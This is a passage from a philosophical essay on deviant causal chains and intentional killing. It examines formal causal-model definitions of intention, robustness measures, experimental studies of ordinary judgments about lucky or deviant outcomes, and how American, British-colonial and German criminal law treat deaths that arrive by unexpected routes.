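The simplest repair is to add that the means the agent intended must occur, which is a version of Shaffer's condition. When firing costs 1, the gunman's intended means is the hit. The bullet misses in the stampede setting, so the repaired definition excludes that death. (When firing is free, both the hit and the stampede count as intended means. They never occur together, so the condition has to require at least one of them, and it then lets the stampede back in.)

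This repair fails if the bullet only grazes the man. Suppose it scratches his arm, the noise startles the herd, and the pigs trample him to death. The hit occurred, as the gunman intended, but it had nothing to do with the death. Replacing "hit" with "fatal wound" does not solve the problem. Suppose the bullet gives the man a wound that would have killed him within the hour, but the pigs trample him to death within a minute. The fatal wound occurred, but the pigs still killed him.

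So the death must come about *through* the intended means. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) offers a way to formalize this. One event is a direct cause of a second if it belongs to a set of actual events that guarantees the second whatever else happens, and the set would not guarantee the second without the first. An event causes a result along a path if each event on the path is a direct cause of the next. Beckers also requires that at least one alternative to the event that starts the path would not have led to the result along the same path or any part of it.

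This definition lets us require the shot to cause the death along a path that includes the hit. An ordinary killing by the bullet meets this requirement, but the case of the grazing bullet does not, because the scratch does not directly cause anything that leads to the death.

In the slow-wound case, if the model contains only the equation "the man dies if he has a fatal wound or the pigs trample him", the wound guarantees the death by itself and wrongly counts as a direct cause. To fix this, the modeller has to add a variable for dying *of the wound*, which happens only if the pigs don't kill him first. Beckers does the same in a case with two assassins, where one bullet arrives too late because the victim has already collapsed.

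Beckers's own definition of responsibility requires the action to cause the outcome, but the causal path need not match the agent's plan. The agent must also believe that an alternative action would have made the outcome less likely, or equally likely but with less chance that the agent's own action would cause it. On this definition, the gunman is responsible for the stampede death because his shot caused it and raised its probability from 0 to 0.604. That seems correct, because responsibility in Beckers's sense is weaker than blame and does not require intention.

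A better definition of causation can remove some deviant cases without mentioning plans. In an example that Beckers adapts from Halpern and Pearl, A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot, so C shoots the prisoner instead. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, A's loading the gun is part of a cause of the death, so if A wanted the prisoner dead and expected B to shoot, A would have intended the death, caused it, and seen it happen. On Beckers's definition, the loading was not a cause at all. This change does not remove the pigs example, because the gunman's shot did cause the death.

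### A fluke along the planned path

The path requirement fails when something freakish happens on the planned path. Suppose a small part of the 0.6, say 0.001, consists of shots that go wide and glance off a lamp post into the man. The shot then causes a hit, the hit causes a fatal wound, and the wound causes the death. This is the path the gunman intended, but the case is much like the ricochet that hits the burglar, which is unintentional on Brand's theory.

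One could add a variable for the ricochet and exclude paths that contain it. But every path contains events the agent never thought about, such as the chemical reactions in the gunpowder, and the equations do not show which of these events matter.

A more promising idea is that the ricochet succeeded only because the conditions were exactly as they were. We could keep the shot fixed, vary the surroundings slightly, and require the man to die by the intended means in most of the resulting cases. An aimed shot would still hit if the breeze were a little stronger, but the ricochet would probably miss.

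Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, proposes a measure of this kind, based on James Woodward's work on causes that are insensitive to background circumstances. Usher holds that how responsible an agent is for an outcome depends on how robust the causal chain is from the agent's intention and beliefs to the outcome. One way to measure robustness is to keep the action fixed and find the fraction of nearby possible worlds in which the effect occurs. Someone who shoots a man in the heart causes his death much more robustly than someone who intends a man's death but lets him flee through a jungle where one traveller in ten dies. Similarly, a free kick that bends around the defensive wall would still have gone in if the defenders had stood slightly differently, unlike one that goes in off the wall.

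Usher's measure counts worlds in which the effect occurs by any route, so it cannot replace the path requirement. The bang would have startled the pigs wherever the bullet went, so if the nearby worlds keep the herd where it was, the man dies in nearly all of them and his death by stampede is highly robust. If those worlds also vary the herd's position, his death is not robust at all. A structural causal model contains no measure of distance between settings, so the modeller has to choose which worlds count as nearby.

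Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock rank circumstances by how normal they are, which gives the modeller some guidance. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses David Lewis's example of writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter wins one candidate a job, which displaces a second candidate, who displaces a third. The third moves to another university, meets a spouse there and has a child, who later dies. Lewis says that the letter was a cause of the death, though a very sensitive one. On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, causation weakens along a chain as the circumstances it requires become more abnormal, not simply as the number of links grows. This helps with the gunman, because a herd that happens to be facing the victim is fairly abnormal, which weakens the causal link between the shot and the death. But the link would be weakened equally if someone had waited weeks for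 the herd to be in that position and then used it to kill.

Robustness also differs from a high probability of success. Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, compare two drugs for a condition from which 20 per cent of patients recover untreated. With the first drug, 60 per cent of patients recover in each of two equally likely circumstances. With the second, everyone recovers in one circumstance, but only 20 per cent recover in the other, the same as without treatment. Both drugs have an overall success rate of 60 per cent, but the first is more robust because it works in both circumstances. A robustness condition therefore can't be defined by the overall probability of a hit alone.

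Keeping the action fixed raises a further problem. Usher thinks that robustness comes mainly from the agent's ability to adjust, as when a murderer keeps the gun on a victim who moves. A victim who steps aside in a nearby world survives if the fixed action is one particular shot, but dies if it is a policy of aiming at him wherever he goes. Ward and colleagues' models contain policies and can represent this difference, but a model in which the agent can only choose whether to fire cannot.

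A strict threshold excludes every assassin who hits his target from too far away, whichever version one adopts, and so settles the dispute about lucky success by stipulation. Usher's graded version avoids this, but it gives a degree of responsibility rather than determining whether the agent killed intentionally.

One can also add McDonnell's proportionality condition to the equations by giving the gunman the option of firing into the air. The condition excludes the stampede death without mentioning means, because a shot into the air would also have startled the pigs. But it doesn't exclude the ricochet, because a shot into the air would have missed the lamp post.

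### An agent who does not mind the route

Even together, the path and robustness requirements do not account for what the agent planned. Imagine two gunmen who both give the stampede a probability of 0.004 and value the death at 10. One simply aims at the man and does not mind how he dies. The other is relying on the herd as a backup in case he misses. Both miss, and the pigs kill both victims.

The backup gunman seems to have a better claim to have killed intentionally, although his backup was unlikely to work. The indifferent gunman is in much the same position as the original one, since he is content with the route but doesn't plan to use it. But the two have the same probabilities, utilities and options, so the definitions must treat them alike, however much firing lowers their utility. If firing doesn't lower it at all, both intend the stampede, and both meet every requirement if we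 also keep the herd in place when we test for robustness. If firing lowers it by 1, neither intends the stampede, and the repaired definition excludes both deaths.

A defender could reply that the two gunmen would differ in what they did next. After a miss, the backup gunman would drive the pigs towards his victim if he could, while the indifferent one might just reload. This is a good reply, and a model with several decisions could represent that difference. But it doesn't help if the herd reaches the man before either gunman can act, unless the modeller includes decisions that neither had the chance to make. Ward and colleagues restrict their definitions to a single decision and leave the extension to several for future work.

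### How finely to divide the hits

So far, the model has treated all hits as one kind of event. Suppose the modeller instead distinguishes hits to the chest, with a probability of 0.5, from hits to the head, with a probability of 0.1. Nothing about the gunman or his chances has changed. When firing costs 1, the guaranteed deaths must still have a total probability of at least 0.504. Hits to the chest alone fall short of this. Adding hits to the head is enough, but so is adding the stampede (0.5 + 0.004 = 0.504), and in that case both the chest hits and the stampede are needed. The stampede therefore counts as intended after all.

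The next table gives the verdicts for several costs. The verdicts on whether the gunman intends the stampede, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, are the same as those on whether he intentionally causes the death by stampede, under Ward and colleagues' definition.

| Cost of firing | Probability that must be guaranteed | Stampede counts, with one kind of hit | Stampede counts, with two kinds of hit |
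|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.604 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.554 | no | no |
| 1 | 0.504 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.404 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.004 | yes | yes |

The odd result holds at any cost from 1 up to just below 1.04, so it does not depend on the exact tie at 1. The last row has a different explanation. When firing costs 6, it is only just worthwhile, so even the very small guarantee that the stampede alone provides is enough to keep the gunman at home.

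Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the division doesn't even have to concern the bullet. Dividing every setting by whether a cloud covers the sun, with a probability of one in six, has the same effect at a cost of 1. The cloudless hits have a probability of 0.5, and adding both kinds of stampede brings the total to exactly 0.504. The modeller could forbid irrelevant divisions, but would need a rule for deciding which are relevant. Grinfeld and colleagues measure robustness by counting circumstances, which raises the same question. The bullet hits in one setting out of three before we divide the hits into chest and head, and in two out of four afterwards.

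Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. One of their own examples is the loop version of the trolley problem, in which the side track rejoins the main one and the trolley stops before reaching the five people only because it hits a man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, a bystander who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only a variable for his death, the bystander intends to kill him. They suggest that the simpler model suits someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

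Beckers suggested another example to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. A student values good grades at 10 and a job at 10, and studying subtracts 1. Good grades will get her the job, so studying is worth 19 in total. If the job alone were guaranteed, not studying would be worth only 10, but if the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20. The definition therefore implies that she intends the grades but not the job, although she wants both equally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner correct this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from the grades.

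These examples are less worrying than the divided hits, because each choice of variables corresponds to a different way the agent might think about the situation. A gunman's knowledge that a bullet can hit the chest or the head does not make the pigs part of his plan.

### The single decision node

None of these repairs affects basic deviance. Suppose the gunman has a rifle on a stand, carefully aimed at the man, and is about to fire. The thought of killing so unnerves him that his finger jerks and pulls the trigger. The bullet hits the man and kills him, and would have done so even in a slightly stronger breeze. The gunman also preferred firing to the alternative he had. If the model records only that he fired, he meets every requirement, because they all concern what happens after the action variable has taken its value.

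One could replace the single variable with two. Zhou (2017), in *Cost and Actual Causation*, treats every intentional action as an intention followed by a motion, and holds that the action causes a result only if both the intention and the motion cause it. Zhou introduced this requirement to deal with a different problem. An assistant bodyguard puts a harmless antidote in a man's coffee, and Buddy then adds a poison that the antidote counteracts. The man survives, and Buddy would not have added the poison if the antidote had not been there. Without the requirement, Zhou's definition implies that the poisoning caused the man's survival. Giving the intentions their own variables removes this implication.

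However, the requirement doesn't exclude the nervous gunman. As with the climber, his intention made him nervous, and his nervousness caused the movement. The movement caused the death, so both the intention and the movement are causes of the death. Excluding him requires the sensitivity condition, which doesn't concern means, paths or robust results.

Beckers includes control among the conditions for responsibility but then assumes that agents always meet it. Beckers suggests that a computer system's action can count as under its control if it results from the correct operation of the system's program. This assumption is workable if someone can say what correct operation is. Applying the same test to a person would require us to know already that the gunman's finger did not move the way fingers move when people fire on purpose.

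## How people judge intended harm that arrives by the wrong route

Philosophers usually test definitions of intentional action against verdicts they expect everyone to share, such as the verdict that the gunman did not intentionally kill the victim whom the pigs trampled. Psychologists have put similar cases to larger groups of people, asking both how much the agent is to blame and whether the agent caused the harm intentionally. A strange route to the result affects the two answers differently.

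### Whether a strange route reduces blame

In 2003, David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Paul Bloom asked whether people blame a killer less when his intention causes the death by a deviant route. They adapted cases from Chisholm and kept the motive and the outcome the same. People held the killer less responsible when the death came about this way than when the murder went to plan. In the last of four experiments, this difference disappeared when the researchers asked for a considered, rational judgment instead of a gut feeling. People apparently reject the difference on reflection, perhaps because both killers set out to do the same thing.

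Plaks and Robinson (2015), in *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, introduce their experiments with a version of Chisholm's nephew. The nephew, J.G., is thinking about killing his uncle when he tries to brake for the pedestrian and accidentally hits the accelerator. They say that J.G. has "distal intent", because his mind is on the goal, but lacks "proximal intent", which is awareness of and control over the act itself.

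Their first experiment tests this distinction with a different story, which they gave to 149 undergraduates in Toronto. Alex wants to kill Linda and plans to drown her in a lake. Participants read one of four versions and rated Alex's responsibility, blame and intentionality, and how negatively others should judge him, on scales from 0 to 6. The average of the four ratings was:

- 5.69 when he drowned her deliberately, as planned;
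- 5.07 when he had the killing in mind but she died while trying to escape;
- 4.34 when he deliberately pulled a rope, without the killing in mind, and this killed her;
- 3.67 when he had neither kind of intent.

The deviant death in the second version reduced the average by only about six tenths of a point. Plaks and Robinson combined the four ratings because the ratings were so closely correlated, so the result doesn't show whether people thought the killing was less intentional or only less blameworthy.

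The size of the discount also depends on who is judging. Half the participants read that the events took place in Russia rather than Canada, on the theory that people think about distant events more in terms of goals. When Alex had only the goal in mind, these participants judged him more harshly than the others did. In later experiments, people who believed more strongly in free will gave harsher ratings to an agent who controlled the act without having the goal in mind, but not to one who had only the goal in mind.

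Judging responsibility is more complicated when the chain includes a second person. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which one man tells another to carry out an attack. In the first, 90 people read that Adam had instructed Ben to attack Veronica, who died of her injuries. They divided 100 points between the two men, giving Ben an average of 58.4 for causing the death and 54.2 for blame. This chain is not deviant, since Ben attacked her as instructed.

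The second experiment, with 256 people, comes closer. In one version, Veronica survives the attack with a damaged leg, which later makes her fall down a flight of stairs and die. Later events like this led people to rate both men as less of a cause and to think they deserved less punishment, but had no significant effect on blame. The stories left it unclear whether either man wanted her dead. In the fourth experiment, 384 people were told what each man intended, and the later event had no significant effect on ratings of cause, blame or punishment. So the route to the harm may affect people's judgments mainly when they are unsure what the agent intended.

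Adam's intention also affected how people compared him with Ben. In the third experiment, with 136 people, Adam sometimes wanted Veronica killed and sometimes only wanted her "roughed up". When he wanted her killed, people did not judge the two men significantly differently. When he only wanted her roughed up, they judged him less harshly than Ben, and there was no evidence that it mattered whether Ben had decided to kill her or had killed her by accident.

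The wording of the question probably matters as well. In *Mental states*, a review of moral psychology, Kupfer et al. (2026) conclude that outcomes affect judgments of blame and punishment, whereas judgments of wrongness depend largely on mental states. If so, a deviant causal route should soften people's judgments of a killer less when they are asked how *wrong* his action was than when they are asked how much blame he deserves.

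### The novice's lucky shot

Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked undergraduates in 1997 what it means to do something intentionally, and arrived at five components: desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness of what one is doing. In 2003, Knobe tested the role of skill with a story about Jake, who wants to win a rifle contest. Jake aims at the bull's-eye and presses the trigger, but his hand slips and the shot goes wild. The bullet hits the bull's-eye anyway. *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021) reports that 28 per cent of Knobe's participants said Jake hit it intentionally, compared with 79 per cent when Jake was an expert who fired a perfect shot.

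Knobe also wrote a version in which Jake shoots at his aunt to inherit her money. His hand slips in the same way, and the bullet hits her in the heart. This time people generally said he killed her intentionally.

In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien repeated the experiment with 198 Americans. Each read all four stories and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Jake acted intentionally. The average was 6.65 when Jake was an expert and 5.19 when he was a novice, but skill made much less difference when he was shooting at his aunt.

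These stories differ in more than their morality. Steve Guglielmo and Malle pointed out that people may think it easier to kill someone than to hit a bull's-eye. The novice's story is also not a pure case of lucky success, because his hand slips. *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance* (Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney, 2015) discusses earlier answers to stories like these and quotes a participant who says that Jake "didn't mean to fire the gun at that point in time". That is closer to a complaint about basic deviance than about luck. We therefore can't infer from Knobe's figure of 28 per cent what people would say about a novice who holds the rifle steady and gets lucky.

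Experiments with gumball machines separate luck from skill more clearly. Ericson and colleagues (2023), whose results Quillien describes, told people about a child who wants a pink gumball and gets one from a machine that dispenses them at random. People were more willing to say she got it intentionally if most of the gumballs in the machine were pink, and also if she had chosen that machine over one with mostly grey gumballs. The second result fits the earlier objection to counting Mike's dice throw as intentional, because choosing the machine lets the child's desire affect her chances.

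Whether people call an action intentional sometimes depends more on the actual odds of success than on what the agent believes the odds are. Mele and Fiery Cushman described Earl, an excellent bowler who wrongly thinks the pins are made of stone and he has almost no chance of knocking them down. He knocks them down easily, and most people said he did it intentionally. But good odds are not always enough. In another experiment, a game-show contestant presses a button that is supposed to open one of ten doors at random. Someone has secretly fixed the button to open door three, the one she wants, and people denied that she opened it intentionally.

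Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) offer a possible explanation in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*. They argue, with experimental support, that luck can undermine a person's knowledge of how to do something, and that the person then doesn't do it intentionally. The contestant has no idea that her button is reliable, so she hardly knows how to open door three. Earl's case is harder to explain this way, but he does at least know how to bowl. Quillien suggests instead that people see a rigged machine as abnormal and imagine what would have happened if it had worked at random.

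### From a ricochet to a boy with a vase

Sousa and colleagues tested how strange a route can become before people stop calling the result intentional. They divided 306 Americans among ten stories, about 30 to each. In five of the stories, Sam wants to upset his neighbour by breaking an inherited vase. In the other five, Fred has to break a vase to win a game. Each man fires a rifle from 100 metres and his shot goes wild, but the vase breaks anyway.

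In the mildest version, the bullet bounces off a rock into the vase. In the next, it hits the tyre of a passing car, and the car crashes into a post, which brings a branch down onto the vase. The third version adds a rolling log, a mousetrap and a startled squirrel that knocks the vase over. In the fourth, a dog chasing the squirrel knocks it over. In the fifth, a boy who has lost sight of the squirrel throws the vase after it in frustration.

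Participants first said how much blame or credit the man deserved, then whether it sounded right to say he broke the vase, and finally whether it sounded right to say he broke it intentionally. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What broke the vase | Sam: blame | Sam broke it | Sam broke it intentionally | Fred: credit | Fred broke it | Fred broke it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
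| Bullet, off a rock | 5.87 | 5.77 | 5.71 | 3.93 | 4.87 | 4.30 |
| Branch | 5.89 | 4.43 | 5.14 | 3.06 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| Squirrel | 5.23 | 4.30 | 4.67 | 2.59 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Dog | 5.10 | 3.52 | 4.26 | 2.08 | 1.53 | 1.86 |
| Boy | 4.73 | 2.53 | 2.80 | 2.55 | 1.72 | 1.93 |

People rated Sam's act as more intentional than Fred's at every level of deviance. The difference was statistically significant at the first four levels but not at the fifth, and Sousa and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry holds except in the most extreme case. That exception is uncertain. If the asymmetry vanished at the fifth level, its size should depend on the level of deviance, but their direct test found no significant evidence of that (*p* = 0.186).

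The fifth story is stranger than the fourth, but it also differs in that a person decides to throw the vase. Several participants gave this as their reason for saying that the gunman had not broken it. Sam's rating may therefore have dropped from 4.26 to 2.80 for the same reason that Peacocke reached his verdict on the neurophysiologist, which is that another person's decision takes over the causal chain.

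The table also shows that, from the branch onwards, people agreed more, on average, that Sam broke the vase *intentionally* than that he broke it at all. This is odd, because nobody can break a vase intentionally without breaking it. Some participants must have taken the last question to be about what Sam intended.

### Why immoral aims make a difference

Sousa and colleagues explain the asymmetry by saying that "intentionally" has two meanings. In the simpler sense, which is close to the bare definition, people do something intentionally if they intended to do it and did it. In the more demanding sense, which is a version of plan-matching, they must also have done it by the steps they planned. When people think about blaming Sam, they care most about what he decided to do, so they use the simpler sense. Credit for winning a game can depend on how the player won, so more people use the demanding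 sense for Fred.

Participants' written reasons fit this explanation. One said of Sam that "the alternate circumstances are irrelevant", while another said that Fred had not meant to break the vase with a ricochet. An experiment by Falkenstien also supports it. She prompted people to consider either why a marksman wanted to hit his target or how he managed it. The prompt changed their ratings when he shot at a bull's-eye but not when he shot at his aunt. This is the expected result if both senses come to mind in the contest and only one in the murder.

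A second explanation is that the wish to blame someone distorts judgment. In *Culpable Control and Causal Deviance*, Alicke and Rose defend a "culpable control model", on which people who disapprove of an agent interpret unclear evidence about causes and intentions in ways that support blame. In one experiment, a man comes home and shoots someone he finds on his stairs. Participants judged him more of a cause of the death when the victim was a doctor who had come to feed the cat than when the victim was a burglar. The difference disappeared when participants read that a brain aneurysm had struck the victim at virtually the same moment. The effect of sympathy thus seems to depend on how open the evidence is to interpretation.

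Alicke and Rose use "causal deviance" for any sequence of events that departs from what the agent expected or wanted, including failed attempts and side effects. Much of their evidence therefore does not concern deviant chains in the narrower sense. *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame* (Rogers, Alicke and colleagues, 2019) comes closer. In one story, given to 234 students, Melissa, who has never fired a gun, shoots at her husband from her car without aiming and hits him in the heart. On a scale from 0 (completely accidental) to 10 (completely intentional), students rated the killing 7.69 on average when she had abused him and 6.31 when he had abused her. The two groups' ratings of how much she wanted to kill him did not differ significantly.

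In another of their experiments, with 93 students, Melissa fires a warning shot at what she thinks is an intruder. It ricochets and misses her neighbour by less than an inch. The students said she came closer to killing him when she was described as the quarrelsome one than when he was (9.53 against 8.00), though the bullet took the same path in both versions. The blame explanation predicts this result, but two meanings of "intentionally" cannot explain it, because the question was about closeness.

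In a third experiment, 299 students read about a pilot whom a hijacker forces at gunpoint to fly to Cuba. Their agreement that he flew there intentionally averaged 6.70 out of 10 if he had already been planning to divert the plane, 5.30 if he was only delighted to go, and 3.91 if the story did not mention his wishes. The hijacker's threat would have been enough to make him go, so people seem more willing to call an action intentional when the person already intended it, even if that intention may not have helped cause it.

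However, these experiments don't establish that blame comes first. Rogers and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a bad impression increases blame, blame affects judgments such as how likely Melissa thought she was to succeed, and those judgments affect judgments of intent. They did not manipulate the wish to blame itself, and the same correlations could arise if people judged the abuser's act more intentional and blamed her more as a result. An agent's past can also be legitimate evidence. A pilot who had planned to fly to Cuba wanted to go there, and people may reasonably suspect that a violent spouse meant to kill. Sousa and colleagues found that blame ratings statistically account for the asymmetry, but this also doesn't establish whether blame affects judgments of intent or the reverse.

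In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe defends a third explanation, that moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily understand minds and causes, so their influence is not an error. His best-known evidence concerns side effects. A company chairman starts a profitable programme, saying that he doesn't care that it will harm the environment. People say that he harmed the environment intentionally, but when the programme will help the environment and he is just as indifferent, they don't say that he helped it intentionally. Sousa and colleagues object that Knobe's account does not mention blame, which explained the asymmetry in their data. That objection is rather weak, since people's ratings of blame presumably rise with almost any moral judgment against the agent.

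Quillien and German propose that people call a result intentional to the extent that it happened because of the agent's attitude towards it. Since people generally regard a violation of a norm as a stronger cause, the theory tries to explain the influence of morality without a special moral component or a second meaning of "intentionally". Quillien's marksman experiment supports the link with causation. Agreement that the target was hit because Jake wanted to hit it followed the same pattern as agreement that he hit it intentionally, and predicted the latter better than whether Jake knew how to hit the target or whether pressing the trigger made a hit more likely. But the theory moves the moral influence into judgments of causation, where it could still be a distortion.

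A finding by Cheung and colleagues complicates theories of this kind, which explain causal judgments by what people think would have happened otherwise. Participants thought the victim more likely to have died without the man who carried out the attack (22.6 out of 100) than without the man who ordered it (14.8), yet they rated the man who carried it out as more of a cause.

The vase stories hold the difficulty of the shot constant, so Guglielmo and Malle's point cannot explain why people treat Sam and Fred differently. Thomas Nadelhoffer found that people say someone who prevents a nuclear explosion by luckily guessing a ten-digit code does so intentionally. If good outcomes have a similar effect to bad ones, blame cannot be the whole explanation. Rogers and colleagues, however, describe good motives as producing much lower ratings than bad ones for chance events. A combination of explanations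 is probably most plausible. An ambiguity in "intentionally" best explains how people could agree that Sam broke the vase intentionally while doubting that he broke it, and disapproval best explains why they thought the quarrelsome Melissa's bullet came closer.

### What ordinary verdicts can settle

*The Knobe Effect*, a review of this research, quotes Mele's warning against analysing intentional action without any constraint from the ordinary concept. Sam's rating was 4.26 out of 6 when the dog broke the vase, and that chain is at least as strange as the one with the pigs. Many people might well say, then, that the gunman in the pigs case killed his victim intentionally, which is awkward for philosophers if the ordinary concept does constrain their analysis.

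This does not rescue the bare definition, because Fred's attitudes and movements fit it as well as Sam's do, yet people mostly denied that he broke the vase intentionally when the dog knocked it over. Fred's case is probably the better guide to achieving something intentionally, because people have less reason to use the question to express disapproval. Even so, his ricochet scored 4.30, which is hard to reconcile with Brand's view that any departure from the script makes a result unintentional. In an earlier study by Sousa and Holbrook, most people denied that a contestant whose bullet ricocheted into a bull's-eye had hit it intentionally. The two studies used different questions, but the contrast fits the suggestion that people expect more skill for hitting a bull's-eye than for breaking something.

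Ordinary judgments also conflict with Shaffer's condition that if the end is intentional, the means must be too. Suppose Joan pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random, hoping to open box eight, which contains poison that will kill Bill. Box eight opens, and Bill dies. People tend to say that she killed Bill intentionally but did not intentionally open box eight. A defender of the condition could say that her means was pulling the lever, but her plan also depended on box eight opening.

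Quillien and German explain the climber case by proposing that people have a standard picture of how wants lead to results: the agent weighs the options, makes a decision and acts on it. A route through nervousness is not in that picture, so people don't call the result intentional. The same goes for a bridge that a king's advisers build without asking him, after reading in his brain that he would like one. Quillien and German say that they are defining the ordinary concept, not intentional action itself, and that this makes "in the right way" easier to explain, because they need only say what common sense counts as the right way. That is a fair point, but the singer whose nerves help her stay in tune shows that common sense does not exclude every route involving nervousness, so they would still have to say when nervousness replaces the usual route and when it only assists it.

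The vase ratings support the distinction between attempting something and achieving it intentionally. When the boy threw the vase, people mostly doubted that Sam had broken it, but they still gave him 4.73 out of 6 for blame. However, the question did not specify what the blame was for, and some of it may have been for firing a rifle into his neighbour's front yard.

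## How criminal law treats intended harm that arrives by an unexpected route

The gunman who stampeded the pigs is guilty of attempted murder regardless of what the pigs did, since he fired at a man in order to kill him. A court would have to decide whether he is also guilty of murder. He intended the man's death and his shot caused it, so his only defence is the way it came about. A comment on Guam's criminal code, in PolicyRisk's *Causation Established and Defined*, makes the same point about a victim who dies of fright, exposure or lightning just after an intentional shooting. The causal question there is usually whether the defendant is liable for the greater crime, rather than whether he is liable at all.

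Criminal law traditionally requires two kinds of causal connection. The result must be one that would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and the connection must be strong enough to hold the defendant accountable, a requirement called proximate cause. Robinson (2015), in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*, gives the classic illustration. A man shoots at someone and misses, the victim runs away, and twenty blocks later a piano falls on him from a hoist. The victim would not have been under the piano but for the shot, yet everyone agrees that the gunman is guilty only of attempted murder.

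### The Model Penal Code's test

The Model Penal Code is a model statute on which about three quarters of American states have based much of their criminal law. Its section 2.03 covers crimes such as murder that involve purposely or knowingly causing a result. If the actual result was not within the defendant's purpose or contemplation, he has committed the complete crime only if:

1. the result involves the same kind of injury or harm as he designed or contemplated; and
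2. the result is not "too remote or accidental in its occurrence" for it to be fair to count it when deciding whether he is liable or how serious his offence is.

The gunman with the pigs meets the first condition, because he intended a death and a death occurred. The second is harder to apply. He is guilty only of attempted murder if the pigs are like the piano, but the piano fell twenty blocks away and had nothing to do with gunfire, whereas his shot made the pigs dangerous to the man he aimed at. A jury could reasonably find the death accidental but not very remote. If the bullet had instead ricocheted off a rock and killed the man, a jury would almost certainly convict the gunman of murder.

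The drafters left the jury to decide, by its sense of justice, which routes are too accidental, much as Davidson left "in the right way" unanalysed. Robinson thinks this improves on the earlier fixed rules, but objects that the drafters treated remoteness as a question about the defendant's state of mind. Suppose a man with some medical knowledge aims at his victim's heart but hits a lung, and the victim drowns in his own blood. Nobody thinks the difference should matter. Murder requires an intention to cause death, but not to cause it in a particular way, unless a statute defines a special crime such as killing by poison.

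Robinson adds that the drafters' approach can convict the wrong people. If the gunman shoots at one man and the piano kills a bystander who fled, the Code lets a court transfer the intention to kill from the first man to the second. The court may then never consider whether the death was too remote. Robinson would therefore add a separate requirement that the result not be too remote from the conduct. A draft in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Advisory Group Memo 35* does this by requiring that the result be reasonably foreseeable "in its manner of occurrence". Most American jurisdictions have rejected the Code's provision on causation.

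Robinson is right about the heart and the lung, but the manner of death is sometimes relevant to what the defendant intended. The gunman who planned to kill his enemy with the pigs fires the same shot, with the same consequences, as the one who never noticed them. Under the Code's wording, the death was within the first gunman's purpose, so the question of remoteness does not arise. If remoteness depended only on the physical link between shot and death, both men would have to receive the same verdict. Robinson could reply that a death is not accidental when somebody has arranged it. That seems correct, but it makes the defendant's plan relevant again.

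### When the supposed corpse is still alive

In the best-known real cases, the killers believe their victim is dead before he is. In the Privy Council's *Meli v The Queen* (1954), usually called *Thabo Meli*, four men in Basutoland, now Lesotho, carried out a plan to kill a man and make his death look like an accident. They took him to a hut and struck him over the head. Believing him dead, they rolled him over a low cliff and arranged the scene. According to the medical evidence, the blows were not enough to kill him, and he died of exposure at the foot of the cliff.

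The defence divided the events into two acts. The men intended to kill when they struck him, but the blows did not cause his death. He died because they then left him at the foot of the cliff, thinking they were disposing of a corpse. The defence argued that they therefore never did the fatal act with the intention to kill, and were guilty at most of culpable homicide. The Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for British colonies, held that it was impossible to divide up "what was really one transaction", and upheld the murder convictions.

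That verdict is sensible, though the court reached it by declining to separate acts that the men themselves would have distinguished. It helped that the disposal was part of their original plan. The Fiji Court of Appeal (1968) later held that such a plan was unnecessary. Three men had attacked Ram Kumar and thrown him into a creek, where searchers found his body two weeks after he disappeared, too decomposed for doctors to be certain how he had died. The court held that the men were guilty of murder even if he had drowned and they had thrown him in on the spur of the moment, provided that they had attacked him with the necessary intention and that the attack and the disposal formed an indivisible course of conduct. The prosecution therefore did not have to prove which act had killed him.

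One can also convict the men in *Thabo Meli* without merging their acts. They struck the blows intending to kill, and the blows caused the death, because without them the men would not have taken the victim for dead and left him at the foot of a cliff. The remaining question, as in the pigs example, is whether the route from the blows to the death departed too far from what the men expected.

### The German rule on deviations

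In BGH (2015), Germany's Federal Court of Justice states that an offender's intention must extend to the course of events that leads to the result. Since hardly anyone can foresee that course in every detail, an inessential deviation from what the offender imagined makes no difference. A deviation is inessential if it is foreseeable from general experience and does not justify a different evaluation of the act.

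The standard example is the cesspit case of 1960, summarised in FU Berlin's teaching sheet *Dolus generalis*. During a quarrel, one woman stuffed two handfuls of sand into another's mouth to suffocate her. The victim lost consciousness, and the attacker, thinking she was dead, threw her into a cesspit, where she drowned. An older solution was that a general intention to kill, or *dolus generalis*, continued while the attacker disposed of the supposed corpse. Critics call this a fiction, because nobody intends to kill a person she believes is already dead. The other solution is to consider only the first act. Stuffing sand into the victim's mouth caused her death, and the attacker intended to kill her at that moment, so the attacker is guilty of intentional killing unless the drowning was an essential deviation from the course of events she intended. The court held that it was not. Some scholars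 disagree, and would convict the attacker of attempted killing followed by negligent killing.

The rule also covers deaths that happen earlier than the offender planned. In BGH (2002), three men set out to kill an acquaintance by injecting air into his arm, and beat him to stop him resisting. The needle missed the vein, and even twice as much air would not have killed him. He suffocated on blood from the injuries they had given him. The court convicted the men of a completed killing because the planned and actual courses of events were "equivalent". This was possible only because overpowering the victim already counted as starting the attempt. An offender who causes the death while still preparing the crime is not guilty of intentionally completing it.

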